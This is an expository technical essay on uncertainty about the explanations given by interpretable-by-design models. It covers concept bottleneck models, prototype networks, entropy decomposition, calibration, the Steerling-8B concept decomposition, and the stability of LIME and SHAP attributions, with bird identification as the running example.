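# Uncertainty about explanations in interpretable-by-design models

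## Models that explain their own predictions, and the uncertainty they leave out

An interpretable-by-design model is a machine-learning model that computes its prediction from parts a person can read, so that those parts serve as the explanation. A program that identifies birds in photographs might first decide whether the beak is curved and whether the wing is black, and then choose the species from those answers alone, which makes the answers fairly literally the reason for the choice. Most such models present their reasons as facts, without indicating how far a user can rely on them. Explanatory uncertainty is uncertainty about these reasons, such as whether the beak is curved or whether the choice of species depends on the beak. It differs from predictive uncertainty, which is about the species itself and has a much longer history in machine learning.

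Bird identification is the standard test for these models. The usual dataset, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. For each photograph, one online worker recorded which of 312 visual attributes were present and how certain they were. Misidentifying a bird has few consequences, but researchers have built the same kind of model to grade arthritis in knee x-rays, where a doctor may act on the model's explanation as well as its grade.

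### Explanations from inside and outside a model

An ordinary image classifier is a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters until its outputs match the labels. Nobody can read the reason for a prediction off those parameters, but developers can use a separate method to compute a post-hoc explanation of the trained model's output. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued against relying on such explanations. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it would be equal to that model, and nobody would need the opaque version. A simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. If it is right for 90% of cases, it is wrong for the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones.

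An approximation that matches a model's outputs may not show which variables the model uses. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that used race, and wrongly concluded that COMPAS must use race too. Age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can rely on race and fit well even if COMPAS does not use it.

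A common form of post-hoc explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one method for computing these scores, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?*. To explain why a network labels a photograph "woodpecker", LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the network on each altered version. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original and keeping only a limited number of patches, and uses the fitted weights as the scores. These scores describe the network's behaviour only on images close to that photograph, which partly meets Rudin's objection, though Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a network may be too non-linear even there for any linear explanation to be faithful.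 Rudin also objects that a map of important pixels shows which part of an image a network uses but not what it does with that part. For one photograph of a dog, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" were nearly the same.

The alternative is to restrict the model itself. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, define an interpretable model as one that obeys domain-specific constraints that make it easier for people to understand. For a table of medical records, the constraint might be that the model uses only a few variables. Limiting the variables makes little sense for photographs, but a designer can instead require every prediction to pass through named concepts or comparisons with stored examples. Rudin and colleagues add that such a model lets users decide whether to trust it, but does not itself create trust. It is hard for users to decide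 well if they can see the reason for a prediction but not how well established that reason is.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts from the input, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write it as f(g(x)) in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The network g takes the photograph x and outputs k numbers, one for each concept, and the function f uses them to predict the species. Since f never receives the photograph, all its information about the bird comes from those numbers. For CUB, Koh and colleagues kept 112 of the attributes, used a large image network for g, and made f a single linear layer, so each concept has one weight for each species. A sigmoid function converts each raw concept score to a value between 0 and 1, which can be taken for the probability that the concept is present.

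The two parts can be trained independently, sequentially or jointly. In independent training, f learns from the true concepts; in sequential training, it learns from the outputs of an already trained g; and in joint training, f and g learn together. On test photographs, the independent and sequential models misidentified about 24% of birds and the joint model about 20%, compared with 17.5% for a comparable network trained without concepts. Error on the individual concepts was about 3%, compared with about 9% when Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same concepts from the internal activity of the network trained without them, which is the post-hoc route.

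The user receives the list of 112 concept scores as the explanation and can edit it, such as by setting "red wing" to absent and letting f recompute the species. On the knee x-rays, replacing just two predicted concepts with the values that radiologists had assigned cut the typical error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. In the sequential and joint models, f works on the raw scores, before the sigmoid. Concepts displayed as 0.99 and 0.999 look alike to a reader, but their raw scores are about 4.6 and 6.9, and f can produce quite different predictions from them.

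The concept labels in the running example don't always match what a photograph shows. Koh and colleagues considered the workers' annotations too noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled "black wing". A leg colour is likewise labelled as present even where a branch hides the legs. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species-level labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. A model that predicted what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% on the species-level labels. To score 97%, a model must infer the species from other cues and fill in its typical attributes.

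The same audit tested how well the concepts identify the species. Classifiers given only the true annotations of each photograph identified at most 37.5% of birds correctly, while the reported accuracies of widely used concept models exceed 70%. The 37.5% figure is not a strict ceiling, because the annotations contain mistakes and yes-or-no labels discard degrees of evidence that a network can use. Even so, high concept accuracy on CUB is weak evidence that the listed concepts are visible in the photograph.

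### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an input by its distance to learned typical examples, called prototypes. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018). Its encoder, the main body of an ordinary image network, turns a photograph into a 7 by 7 grid of cells, each holding a few hundred numbers that describe one region. The network also stores ten prototypes for each species, each a list of numbers as long as a cell's. For every prototype, it computes the squared distance d² to each cell and converts this into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The similarity is largest when the cell and the prototype match exactly, and falls towards zero as they move apart. The network takes each prototype's highest similarity on the grid, multiplies it by a weight, and adds up the results to give each species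 a total. A final step converts the totals into probabilities.

During training, Chen and colleagues move each prototype onto the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species, so every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. In their worked example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matches a stored woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499, and the wing matches a stored wing with 4.392. For each match, the explanation gives the region of the new photograph, the training patch it resembles, the similarity score and the weight. The model uses these numbers to classify the photograph, so the explanation is not reconstructed afterwards. Across the six image networks they tried, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points, and with two of them it rose.

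Other versions compare whole images. *Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard form. The encoder produces one list of numbers for the entire input, and the class probabilities come from a weighted sum of its distances to all the prototypes. A decoder turns each prototype back into a picture. The explanation is a set of decoded prototypes, each paired with its distance from the input.

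*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models that work on parts of images, gives three reasons for regarding ProtoPNet as interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decisions rest only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the model's construction. The third has to be tested for each trained network, because image parts that the encoder places close together may not look similar to people.

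### Uncertainty about the prediction

A classifier may give a photograph a 0.5 probability of showing a woodpecker for different reasons. If the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell, the uncertainty is aleatoric, which means it comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and more examples would not remove it. If the photograph is sharp but unlike anything in the training set, models that fit the training data equally well may disagree about it. This uncertainty is epistemic. It comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data could reduce it. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the difference with a coin. Recording more tosses improves the estimate of the coin's bias but never makes the next toss predictable.

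Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires more than one model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) surveys the Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior distribution that gives a probability to every setting of the model's parameters before any data arrive. The posterior distribution updates these probabilities using the training data, raising them for settings that fit the data well and lowering them for the rest. The prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by the posterior. Because the exact posterior can be computed only for the simplest networks, developers often use an ensemble instead, training the same network several times from different random starting points and averaging the outputs.

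The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, defined as H = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible labels. It is 0 bits when one label has probability 1, and 1 bit for an even choice between two labels. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + mutual information between label and model

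The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if one knew which model was right, and people treat it as the aleatoric part. The mutual information is the epistemic part. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as how much knowing the model's parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label.

Two models must decide between "woodpecker" and "not a woodpecker". If one gives "woodpecker" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the total entropy is 1 bit. Each model is fairly sure, with an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits, so 0.47 bits of the total are aleatoric and the remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic. If both models give 0.5 instead, the average and the total entropy are unchanged, but each model has an entropy of 1 bit, so all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. A user who sees only the averaged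 prediction cannot tell these ensembles apart, although more training photographs would probably reduce the disagreement in the first but not the uncertainty that both models share in the second.

The meaning of this split is disputed. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but question whether the two parts measure what their names suggest. Consider a learner that knows nothing about a photograph and treats every probability of "woodpecker" between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. One would expect its epistemic uncertainty to be as high as possible, yet the mutual information is only about 0.28 bits. It reaches the full 1 bit for a learner that has narrowed the probability to two options, exactly 0 or exactly 1. Wimmer and colleagues also point out that the aleatoric part is an average over models that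 may all be wrong, so it is only a guess about the noise in the data. Ensembles of the usual size, five to ten networks, make the estimates coarser still. Gillis and Trappenberg call the split a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric or epistemic depending on the chosen model class and features.

### Calibration of predictions

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Formally, for every p, the share of correct predictions among those made with confidence p should be p. In practice, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap between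 the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a tenth of all predictions have a confidence near 0.9 and 80% of them are correct, that bin adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the error.

Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were very overconfident, and that dividing the raw outputs by a single well-chosen number corrected most of the problem. Their finding applies less well to newer networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that in some newer model families, calibration worsens so slowly as the data drift away from the training set that the loss of accuracy is probably the bigger practical concern. Gillis and Trappenberg likewise describe modern networks as often better calibrated without any correction, but they warn that a classifier calibrated on familiar data can still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar data.

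A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless. If all 200 species were equally common, a program that gave each of them a probability of 0.5% for every photograph would be both. Checking calibration also requires a record of the right answers, which exists for species. It is much less obvious what such a record would contain for the claim that a prediction depends on the beak.

### One explanation, with no doubt attached

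All of these methods apply to the label, not the explanation. The standard concept bottleneck model outputs one list of concept scores, and the standard prototype network outputs one set of distances or similarities. Vadillo and colleagues observe that a network with fixed prototypes can give only a point estimate of how close an input is to each of them. The woodpecker's head scores 6.499, with no indication of what it would have scored if training had produced other prototypes. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction*, treat concept and prototype models as cases of one general form, in which a prediction depends on a small number of basic concepts and their influence scores. They find that both kinds of model leave out uncertainty about the explanation, and that existing designs do not connect confidence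 in the explanation with confidence in the prediction. Sokol and colleagues make a similar criticism of explanation methods in general, most of which ignore even the uncertainty that the underlying model provides.

A concept score of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from a single trained model and doesn't show how much the score would vary between models. If a second model, trained in the same way, gave the same concept 0.1, someone using only the first model would not know that the two disagreed. For this reason, probabilistic versions of both designs replace single prototypes or concept scores with distributions.

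Uncertainty about the label cannot substitute for uncertainty about the explanation. Suppose two concept bottleneck models both give "woodpecker" a probability of 0.9, one because of the red on the head and the other because of the barred back. Their predictions are identical, so the mutual information between label and model is zero, and the ensemble has no epistemic uncertainty about the label. But the feature that explains the prediction still depends on which model the user has.

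## What one can be uncertain about in an explanation

Suppose a concept bottleneck model labels a photograph "woodpecker" and gives "red head: 0.9" as its main reason. A reader could take this to mean that the bird has a red head, that red heads are a good way to recognise woodpeckers, or merely that a certain number inside the model was high. Each reading gives the explanation a different target, which is the fact it should state correctly. Explanatory uncertainty is always uncertainty about some target. For a target T, photograph x and training data D, it is the spread of the probability distribution P(T | x, D), which entropy measures in bits, as it does for a label. A score that changes between training runs is unstable, but we can't call any of its values wrong until we specify what the score should equal.

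### Four targets

Concept presence is whether a concept, such as a bird's red head, is present in this input. Blur or a branch in front of the head creates aleatoric uncertainty, which a second photograph of the same bird would reduce but a larger training set would not. If the concept detector was trained on few photographs of red heads in poor light, more labelled photographs of that kind would help. Concept presence still needs a careful definition, because "grey legs" can be true of a bird whose legs the photograph does not show.

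One can be uncertain about data support, meaning which concepts, prototypes or weights the training data favour. The claim that woodpeckers are recognisable by their red heads, for example, goes beyond one photograph and one trained model. The data may not settle such a claim if many models, called a Rashomon set, fit them about equally well. More data reduce this uncertainty only if they include cases on which these models differ.

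One can be uncertain about meaning, that is, what a named unit inside the model stands for. In a bird classifier, the designers may have called a unit "red head" although it responds to red anywhere on the bird, or carries extra information about the species (concept leakage). Experiments on the unit could settle what it means, for example recolouring the head and leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Collecting more photographs would not settle it if red heads and species remain correlated as before.

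Numerical error arises when an explanation is defined exactly but computed approximately. A typical case is LIME, which has to work from a sample because 50 patches can be greyed out in 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 10¹⁵. Collecting new photographs or labels does not reduce this error, but a larger sample does. The error shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the sample size, so four times the computation halves it.

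### A certain label with an uncertain reason, and the reverse

A training set might contain 1,000 photographs of birds, half of them woodpeckers. In 980 of them, a red head and a barred back are either both present or both absent, and the bird is a woodpecker exactly when both are present. Of the other 20 birds, ten have only the red head and ten have only the barred back, and half of each ten are woodpeckers. To keep the explanation simple, the designer allows a model to use just one concept. Model A gives "woodpecker" a probability of 0.99 if the head is red and 0.01 if not, while model B does the same with the barred back. Each model classifies 990 of the 1,000 birds correctly, and both assign the same probability to the full set of training labels, so the data give no reason to prefer either model.

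A new bird has both markings. Both models give "woodpecker" a probability of 0.99, so the label has only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, none of it epistemic. But if the two models were equally plausible in advance, the probability that the correct model uses the red head is ½. The uncertainty about which concept is used is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for two possible answers. All of it is epistemic, because once the model is known, so is the concept it uses.

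Another thousand ordinary woodpeckers would not change this bit of uncertainty. Each further bird with only one of the markings multiplies the odds by 99 in favour of whichever model classifies it correctly. The bit also depends on limiting each model to one concept. A model that used both could give the 20 mixed birds a probability of 0.5 and would fit the data better, and the explanation would then include both markings. A designer who left barred backs off the list of concepts would also remove the bit, without learning anything about woodpeckers. Sokol and colleagues describe the same dependence for predictions. Far from any training data, linear classifiers may all agree on a label where more flexible quadratic ones disagree, so a restrictive class of models shows less uncertainty on the same evidence. Interpretable-by-design models are deliberately restrictive, so low uncertainty from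 them deserves some suspicion.

The label can also be uncertain when the reason is not. The American crow and the fish crow, both among CUB's 200 species, look so alike that birdwatchers tell them apart mainly by voice. Suppose every model that fits the data gives each species 0.5 for a certain photograph because the plumage is all black. The label then has one full bit of uncertainty and the reason has none. A sound recording would help identify the species. Sokol and colleagues note that a new kind of input can reduce aleatoric uncertainty but often increases epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more inputs needs more data.

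I have made these cases extreme.

In ordinary cases, uncertainty about a prediction may still indicate fairly well how reliable its explanation is. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports strong correlations between epistemic uncertainty and both the stability and the faithfulness of post-hoc explanations, and uses them to decide how much effort each explanation needs. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects explanations where epistemic uncertainty is high.

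The evidence is weaker in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which studies a method that scores each feature by its average effect on the output when it is added to different subsets of the other features. With the trained model held fixed, repeated runs generally disagreed more when the predicted probability was between 0.4 and 0.6. But for predictions above 0.9 or below 0.1, the feature rankings could also differ between runs at least as much as in a randomised baseline. The suggested reason is that the scores in such cases can be small and close together, so slight sampling variation changes their order. Predictive uncertainty may be good enough for deciding which explanations to check first, but it would not flag the woodpecker, for which the two models agree perfectly about the label.

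### The argument from exactness

All of this assumes that an explanation can be wrong. For interpretable-by-design models there is a serious argument that it cannot:

1. The explanation is the computation that produced the prediction.
2. Anyone who has the model can repeat that computation and obtain every number in it exactly.
3. What one knows exactly is not uncertain.
4. Therefore nothing about the explanation is uncertain.

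Rudin argues that interpretable models provide explanations that are faithful to what they compute. "Explanation" here refers to how a model works rather than how the world works, so if a model has learned something false about woodpeckers, that would not be a fault in its explanation.

The argument is strongest for a model small enough to print. Rudin reproduces a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone else. It predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record solely because of his age and sex. This explanation involves no sampling, so it has no numerical error, and nobody needs an experiment to find out what "age" means.

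The facts entered into the list may still be wrong. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS questionnaires, which have over 130 entries, will contain a mistake. At the same rate, about 3% of forms with three entries would contain one, so the shorter model greatly reduces this uncertainty.

Data support is a harder problem for the argument. On records from Broward County, Florida, the rule list and COMPAS have similar false positive and false negative rates, although COMPAS uses far more factors. Rudin also accepts that a small change to the algorithm or dataset may produce a completely different model that is just as accurate. She sees this as an advantage because experts can choose the version they find most interpretable. That is reasonable if the aim is a readable model, but a reader of the list cannot conclude that the Florida data support age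 and sex over other factors.

The opening premise is only partly true for images. Rudin correctly calls the weighted similarities in a prototype network the model's actual computations, but they are only the last ones, and the encoder before them is an ordinary opaque network. Rudin and colleagues distinguish fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation a person can follow, from partially interpretable ones. The rule list is fully interpretable, while concept bottleneck models and prototype networks for photographs are partially interpretable.

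### Steerling-8B

The most ambitious exact explanation so far comes from a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs built with about eight billion parameters. It writes by filling in masked tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every candidate token a raw score before converting the scores into probabilities. An ordinary language model computes the scores from an internal list of numbers, h, that nobody can read. Steerling-8B first splits that list into three parts:

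h = k + u + ε

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, u is a weighted sum of vectors for unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. The score of a token y is the product of h with a fixed vector W_y, so it splits in the same way:

score of y = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Since k is itself a sum, each named concept makes its own contribution to the score. If a concept has an activation of 0.8 and the product of its vector with W_y is 2.5, it adds exactly 2.0 to the score.

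The names come from a concept library called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model tag each one, which produced about 14 million distinct tags. They grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates until about 33,700 concepts remained. They then trained a smaller model, the annotator, to assign these concepts to any passage, and ran it on the training text. Steerling-8B learned its named concepts from the annotator's output.

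No library covers everything in a text, so the model also has about three times as many unnamed concepts. Training pushes these to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the named concepts, and penalises overlap with the named ones. In the finished base model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction, along with the remainder.

### What an exact split leaves open

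The split is exact except for rounding error, and it shows which concept vectors the model used and how much each added. Other explanations from the same model are approximate. Steerling-8B scores the words of its input by averaging over a finite number of steps between a masked word and the actual one. It also retrieves similar training passages with an approximate search, which found the known nearest passage among its top ten results in 96.8% of 1,000 tests. More computation would reduce both errors.

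The equation's exactness is very little evidence that the concepts are meaningful. It would balance just as well if the concept vectors were random, because ε makes up any difference. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the remainder could leave the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous", and they train the model to rely on the remainder less. By their measure, concepts account for about 88% of the total size of the contributions in the base model. This figure pools named and unnamed concepts, so it does not measure how much of a prediction depends on named concepts.

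They tested the names separately. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from lists of typical words, and judged 55% of the lists they rated to form a recognisable concept and 17% to be incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, Atlas's names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, against 3.50 for names that people had written. This is decent evidence that the names suit the library's text. A language model checked whether they also suit the vectors inside Steerling-8B by comparing each sampled concept's name with the tokens that its vector favours most. Its average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues separate causal faithfulness, which concerns a unit's effect on the output, from semantic faithfulness, which concerns its description. In their example, the contribution of a unit called "sports" to the score is exactly right, but its name is incomplete because the unit also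 encodes gender.

One can also be uncertain whether a concept is present. A passage with an activation of 0.8 for "sarcasm" may not be sarcastic, and the labels behind that activation were an annotator's guesses. When a language model rated the relevance of those guesses on unseen passages, the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 2 meant that the concept was at least minimally present.

As for data support, Madsen and colleagues observe that models with the same accuracy can give contradictory explanations of the same input. They therefore use the same concept library and form of split in every training run, so that explanations from different runs share a vocabulary and can be compared. The explanations can still disagree. Models A and B, for example, share a vocabulary of two concepts but give different reasons for the same woodpecker.

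A defender of exactness can reply that many people who ask for an explanation only need to know how the deployed model works. If a court wants to know whether a risk score used a defendant's race, it doesn't matter that an equally accurate model that was never deployed would have used something else. This is right for the rule list, because an auditor can read the answer directly from it. It is also partly right for model A. Someone who knows that A relies on red heads can predict its mistakes on red-headed birds of other species, regardless of what the data support.

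An audit of a model with learned concepts can mislead because a unit's label may not fully describe what the unit encodes. If a "sports" unit also encodes gender, an auditor who sees no contribution from the "gender" unit will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use gender, even though the reported contributions are exact. The audit's findings also apply only to the model examined, and retraining may replace it with one that works differently. Nor does the audit help a doctor who reads "bone spur: present" and wants to know whether the patient's knee has one.

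### Variation from the model and from the method

Researchers who measure the uncertainty of explanations often measure several things at once. According to Sokol and colleagues, work on explanation methods uses "aleatoric" for how much an explanation varies when the input varies, and "epistemic" for how much it varies over repeated runs on the same input, for instance with retrained models. Neither meaning quite matches the one used in the rest of machine learning. Many post-hoc methods are also random, so the variation between runs mixes differences between models with noise from the method.

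A standard identity shows what is mixed. Let S be the score that a method gives to "red head" for one photograph, and M the trained model:

variance of S = average variance of S within a model + variance between models of the average S

Suppose LIME gives the red head an average score of 0.6 in one network and 0.4 in another, and its scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. The variance within each network and the variance between them are then both 0.01. A researcher who retrains the network and runs LIME once each time sees only the total variance, 0.02, and may attribute all of it to the training data, although half comes from LIME's sampling. To separate the two sources, the researcher has to run LIME many times on each network.

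In an interpretable-by-design model with a deterministic computation, the variance within a model is zero because no separate explanation method adds noise. Any variation on retraining comes from differences between the models. Sokol and colleagues therefore conclude that definitions of explanatory uncertainty should start from such models. This benefit is more modest than the one claimed in the argument from exactness, but sounder, because uncertainty about how well the data support an explanation becomes measurable and is not assumed to disappear. They add that interpretable models still lack dedicated, robust techniques for quantifying uncertainty. The variation between retrained models may also miss part of this uncertainty. If every training run settled on red heads, the variance between models would be zero even though barred backs would have worked as well.

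### Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

"The species is unclear because the photograph is blurred" explains an uncertain prediction, while "The label is based on the red head, with probability 0.5" expresses uncertainty about an explanation. The two are easy to confuse because research on both is called uncertainty-aware explanation. In *ConformaDecompose*, Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) distinguish work that uses uncertainty to explain a model's behaviour from work that assesses the uncertainty of explanations, and place their method in the first group.

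Yapicioglu and colleagues start from a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. The interval's width depends on a model's errors on held-out cases. For a car's resale value, the interval may be wide because the held-out cases include very different cars. The researchers gradually reduce the weight of the cases least like the car in question and record how far the interval shrinks. They attribute the lost width to the mixture of cases and treat the rest as width that this procedure cannot reduce. A pricing team can use the result to see why the interval is wide, but the method gives no probability that this explanation is correct. Another way of grouping the held-out cars might attribute a different share of the width to their mixture, and that would be explanatory uncertainty.

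## Unstable feature attributions and error bars for them

Researchers call an explanation unstable if a change that should hardly matter alters it a lot. To test for this, they may alter a photograph slightly, rerun a randomized method such as LIME on the same photograph, or retrain the network. They use "instability" for the results of all three tests, but the tests measure different things, and not every change in an explanation is an error.

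The error in an explanation is the difference between the value it states and its target, so:

change in explanation = change in target + change in error

If LIME runs twice on the same photograph and network, the target (the attribution it is estimating) stays fixed, so any difference between the runs is error. If the red head in the photograph scores 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the other, at least one score is wrong by 0.1 or more. If the photograph changes, the target may change with it, and both explanations may be right. Retraining gives an explanation of the deployed network a new target, but an explanation of what the training data favour keeps the same one, so conflicting explanations from two networks cannot both be right.

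### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a measure of how far an explanation φ moves when the input x moves, the local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = maximum of ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum runs over all inputs x′ within a small distance of x, which they set to 0.1. A value of 5 means that for some nearby input, the explanation moves five times as far as the input does. No particular value counts as good, so they used the estimate only to compare methods. To find the worst x′, a search program computed up to 200 explanations per input, or up to 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower.

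One study tested seven attribution methods on tables, handwritten digits and photographs. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier but not of a small neural network. In one photograph of a dog, a barely visible change moved the probability of "bull mastiff" from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the map of important pixels looked very different. Searching for such changes was too slow to repeat on many photographs, so this example doesn't show how common they are.

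Methods such as LIME, which alter the input and observe the output, were generally less stable than gradient-based methods, which measure how fast the output changes with each pixel. Some of this gap may be sampling noise. If LIME's score for a patch varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, two runs typically differ by about 0.14. When x and x′ are 0.01 apart, the ratio of the score difference to the input difference is then about 14, even if the network treats both inputs identically. Unless LIME uses the same random sample for both inputs, the estimate includes variation between runs as well as the effect of changing the input.

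Gradient methods have no such noise, but their explanations still change. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, on a scale of 0 to 255. The labels stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed. But with each of three gradient-based methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Chance would give about 2% in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The importance maps kept their overall shape under the random noise, so they look less changed than the 30% figure suggests.

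Deliberate changes of the same size altered the attributions more. In one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the region marked as important from the truck to a cloud above it without changing the predicted label. Explanations by example were fragile too. When Ghorbani and colleagues attacked a method that lists the training images that most influenced a prediction, on average only two of its top five images stayed in the top five. Prototype networks, which also explain by example, can be unstable.

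Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the curvature of the network's output. Adding a small change δ to the photograph changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. A linear model w·x has the gradient w everywhere, so H is zero and its map never changes. Deep networks are far from linear. Photographs also contain many numbers, and small changes to them can add up. If w has length 1 and d equal entries, moving every input value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight moves w·x by 0.01 × √d. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528, so w·x moves by about 3.9, which is 388 times as much as with a single-number input. In their tests, the smaller images in another dataset, CIFAR-10, were indeed more robust.

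Smoothing the explanation reduces these changes. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) studies two methods that average over random noise around the input, and proves that the Lipschitz constant of both is at most the network's steepest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Doubling σ halves this limit, but the explanation then describes the network's average behaviour over a wider region, so part of the gain in stability comes from changing what is being explained.

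### When a changed explanation is still correct

Rudin's rule list for predicting arrests shows that a changed explanation may mean little. For a man with two prior offences, the list predicts an arrest because of his age and sex on the day before his 21st birthday, and because of his age and prior offences on the day after. Both explanations are exactly right, even though the input has hardly changed and the prediction is the same.

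Ghorbani and colleagues also attribute the fragility in their results to the network rather than the explanation. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and it was correct both before and after the input changed. An explanation of a steep or sharply curved function should change with the input, and one that did not would omit part of the function's behavior.

Stability does not prove that explanations are good either. A program that answered "because of the red head" for every photograph would give the user no information, yet it would have a Lipschitz estimate of zero, the best possible, and would give the same answer on every rerun and after every retraining. The estimate cannot distinguish this program from a linear model, whose estimate is zero because its weights really are the same everywhere.

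Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask whether an explanation should be stable when the model is not, and answer that it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network wants to see every influence on the output, including background noise that matters for one photograph and not for the next. Someone who wants to learn about birds needs the features that the network uses consistently, so the explanation may need to be even more stable than the network. A change in the explanation that is correct for the first user may therefore be an error for the second.

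Sensitivity to the input is still useful for judging how widely an explanation applies. If the explanation for one photograph fails for a nearly identical one, users cannot rely on it to predict how the network will treat similar birds. Sensitivity may also indicate that a case is ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues found that attributions were less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was high, typically where examples of different classes overlap. In these cases, they suggest showing users a similar example with a different label instead of a list of important features. This is useful advice about which explanation to give, but it does not establish that the unstable attribution was wrong.

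### Error bars for LIME and SHAP

Rerunning a random method gives clearer evidence of error, but it is expensive. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, estimate the variation between runs from a single run. Their method, BayesLIME, turns LIME's linear fit into a Bayesian regression. Each altered photograph is a list z with a 1 for every visible patch and a 0 for every hidden one. The network's output y for that version is modelled as

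y = φ·z + error, where the error has mean 0 and variance σ²/π(z)

The list φ contains the patch scores, and π(z) measures how close the altered photograph is to the original. More distant versions have a larger error variance, so they have less weight in the fit. The scores have a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ². The error variance σ² is also unknown, and Slack and colleagues give it a nearly uninformative prior.

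With these priors, the posterior has an exact formula. Let Z be a table with one row for each of N altered photographs, Π a diagonal matrix of their weights π(z), and Y the list of outputs. For a given σ², the scores have a normal distribution with

mean φ̂ = VZᵀΠY and variance σ²V, where V = (ZᵀΠZ + I)⁻¹

The mean equals LIME's estimate for the same sample and weights, so BayesLIME adds error bars without changing the estimate. V depends on how well the sample separates the patches. If the red head and the barred back were always hidden together, we could not tell from the data which one mattered, and the variances of both scores would be large. Averaging over the unknown σ² gives each score a Student's t distribution, which is nearly normal for large samples. A 95% credible interval is a range that contains 95% of this distribution.

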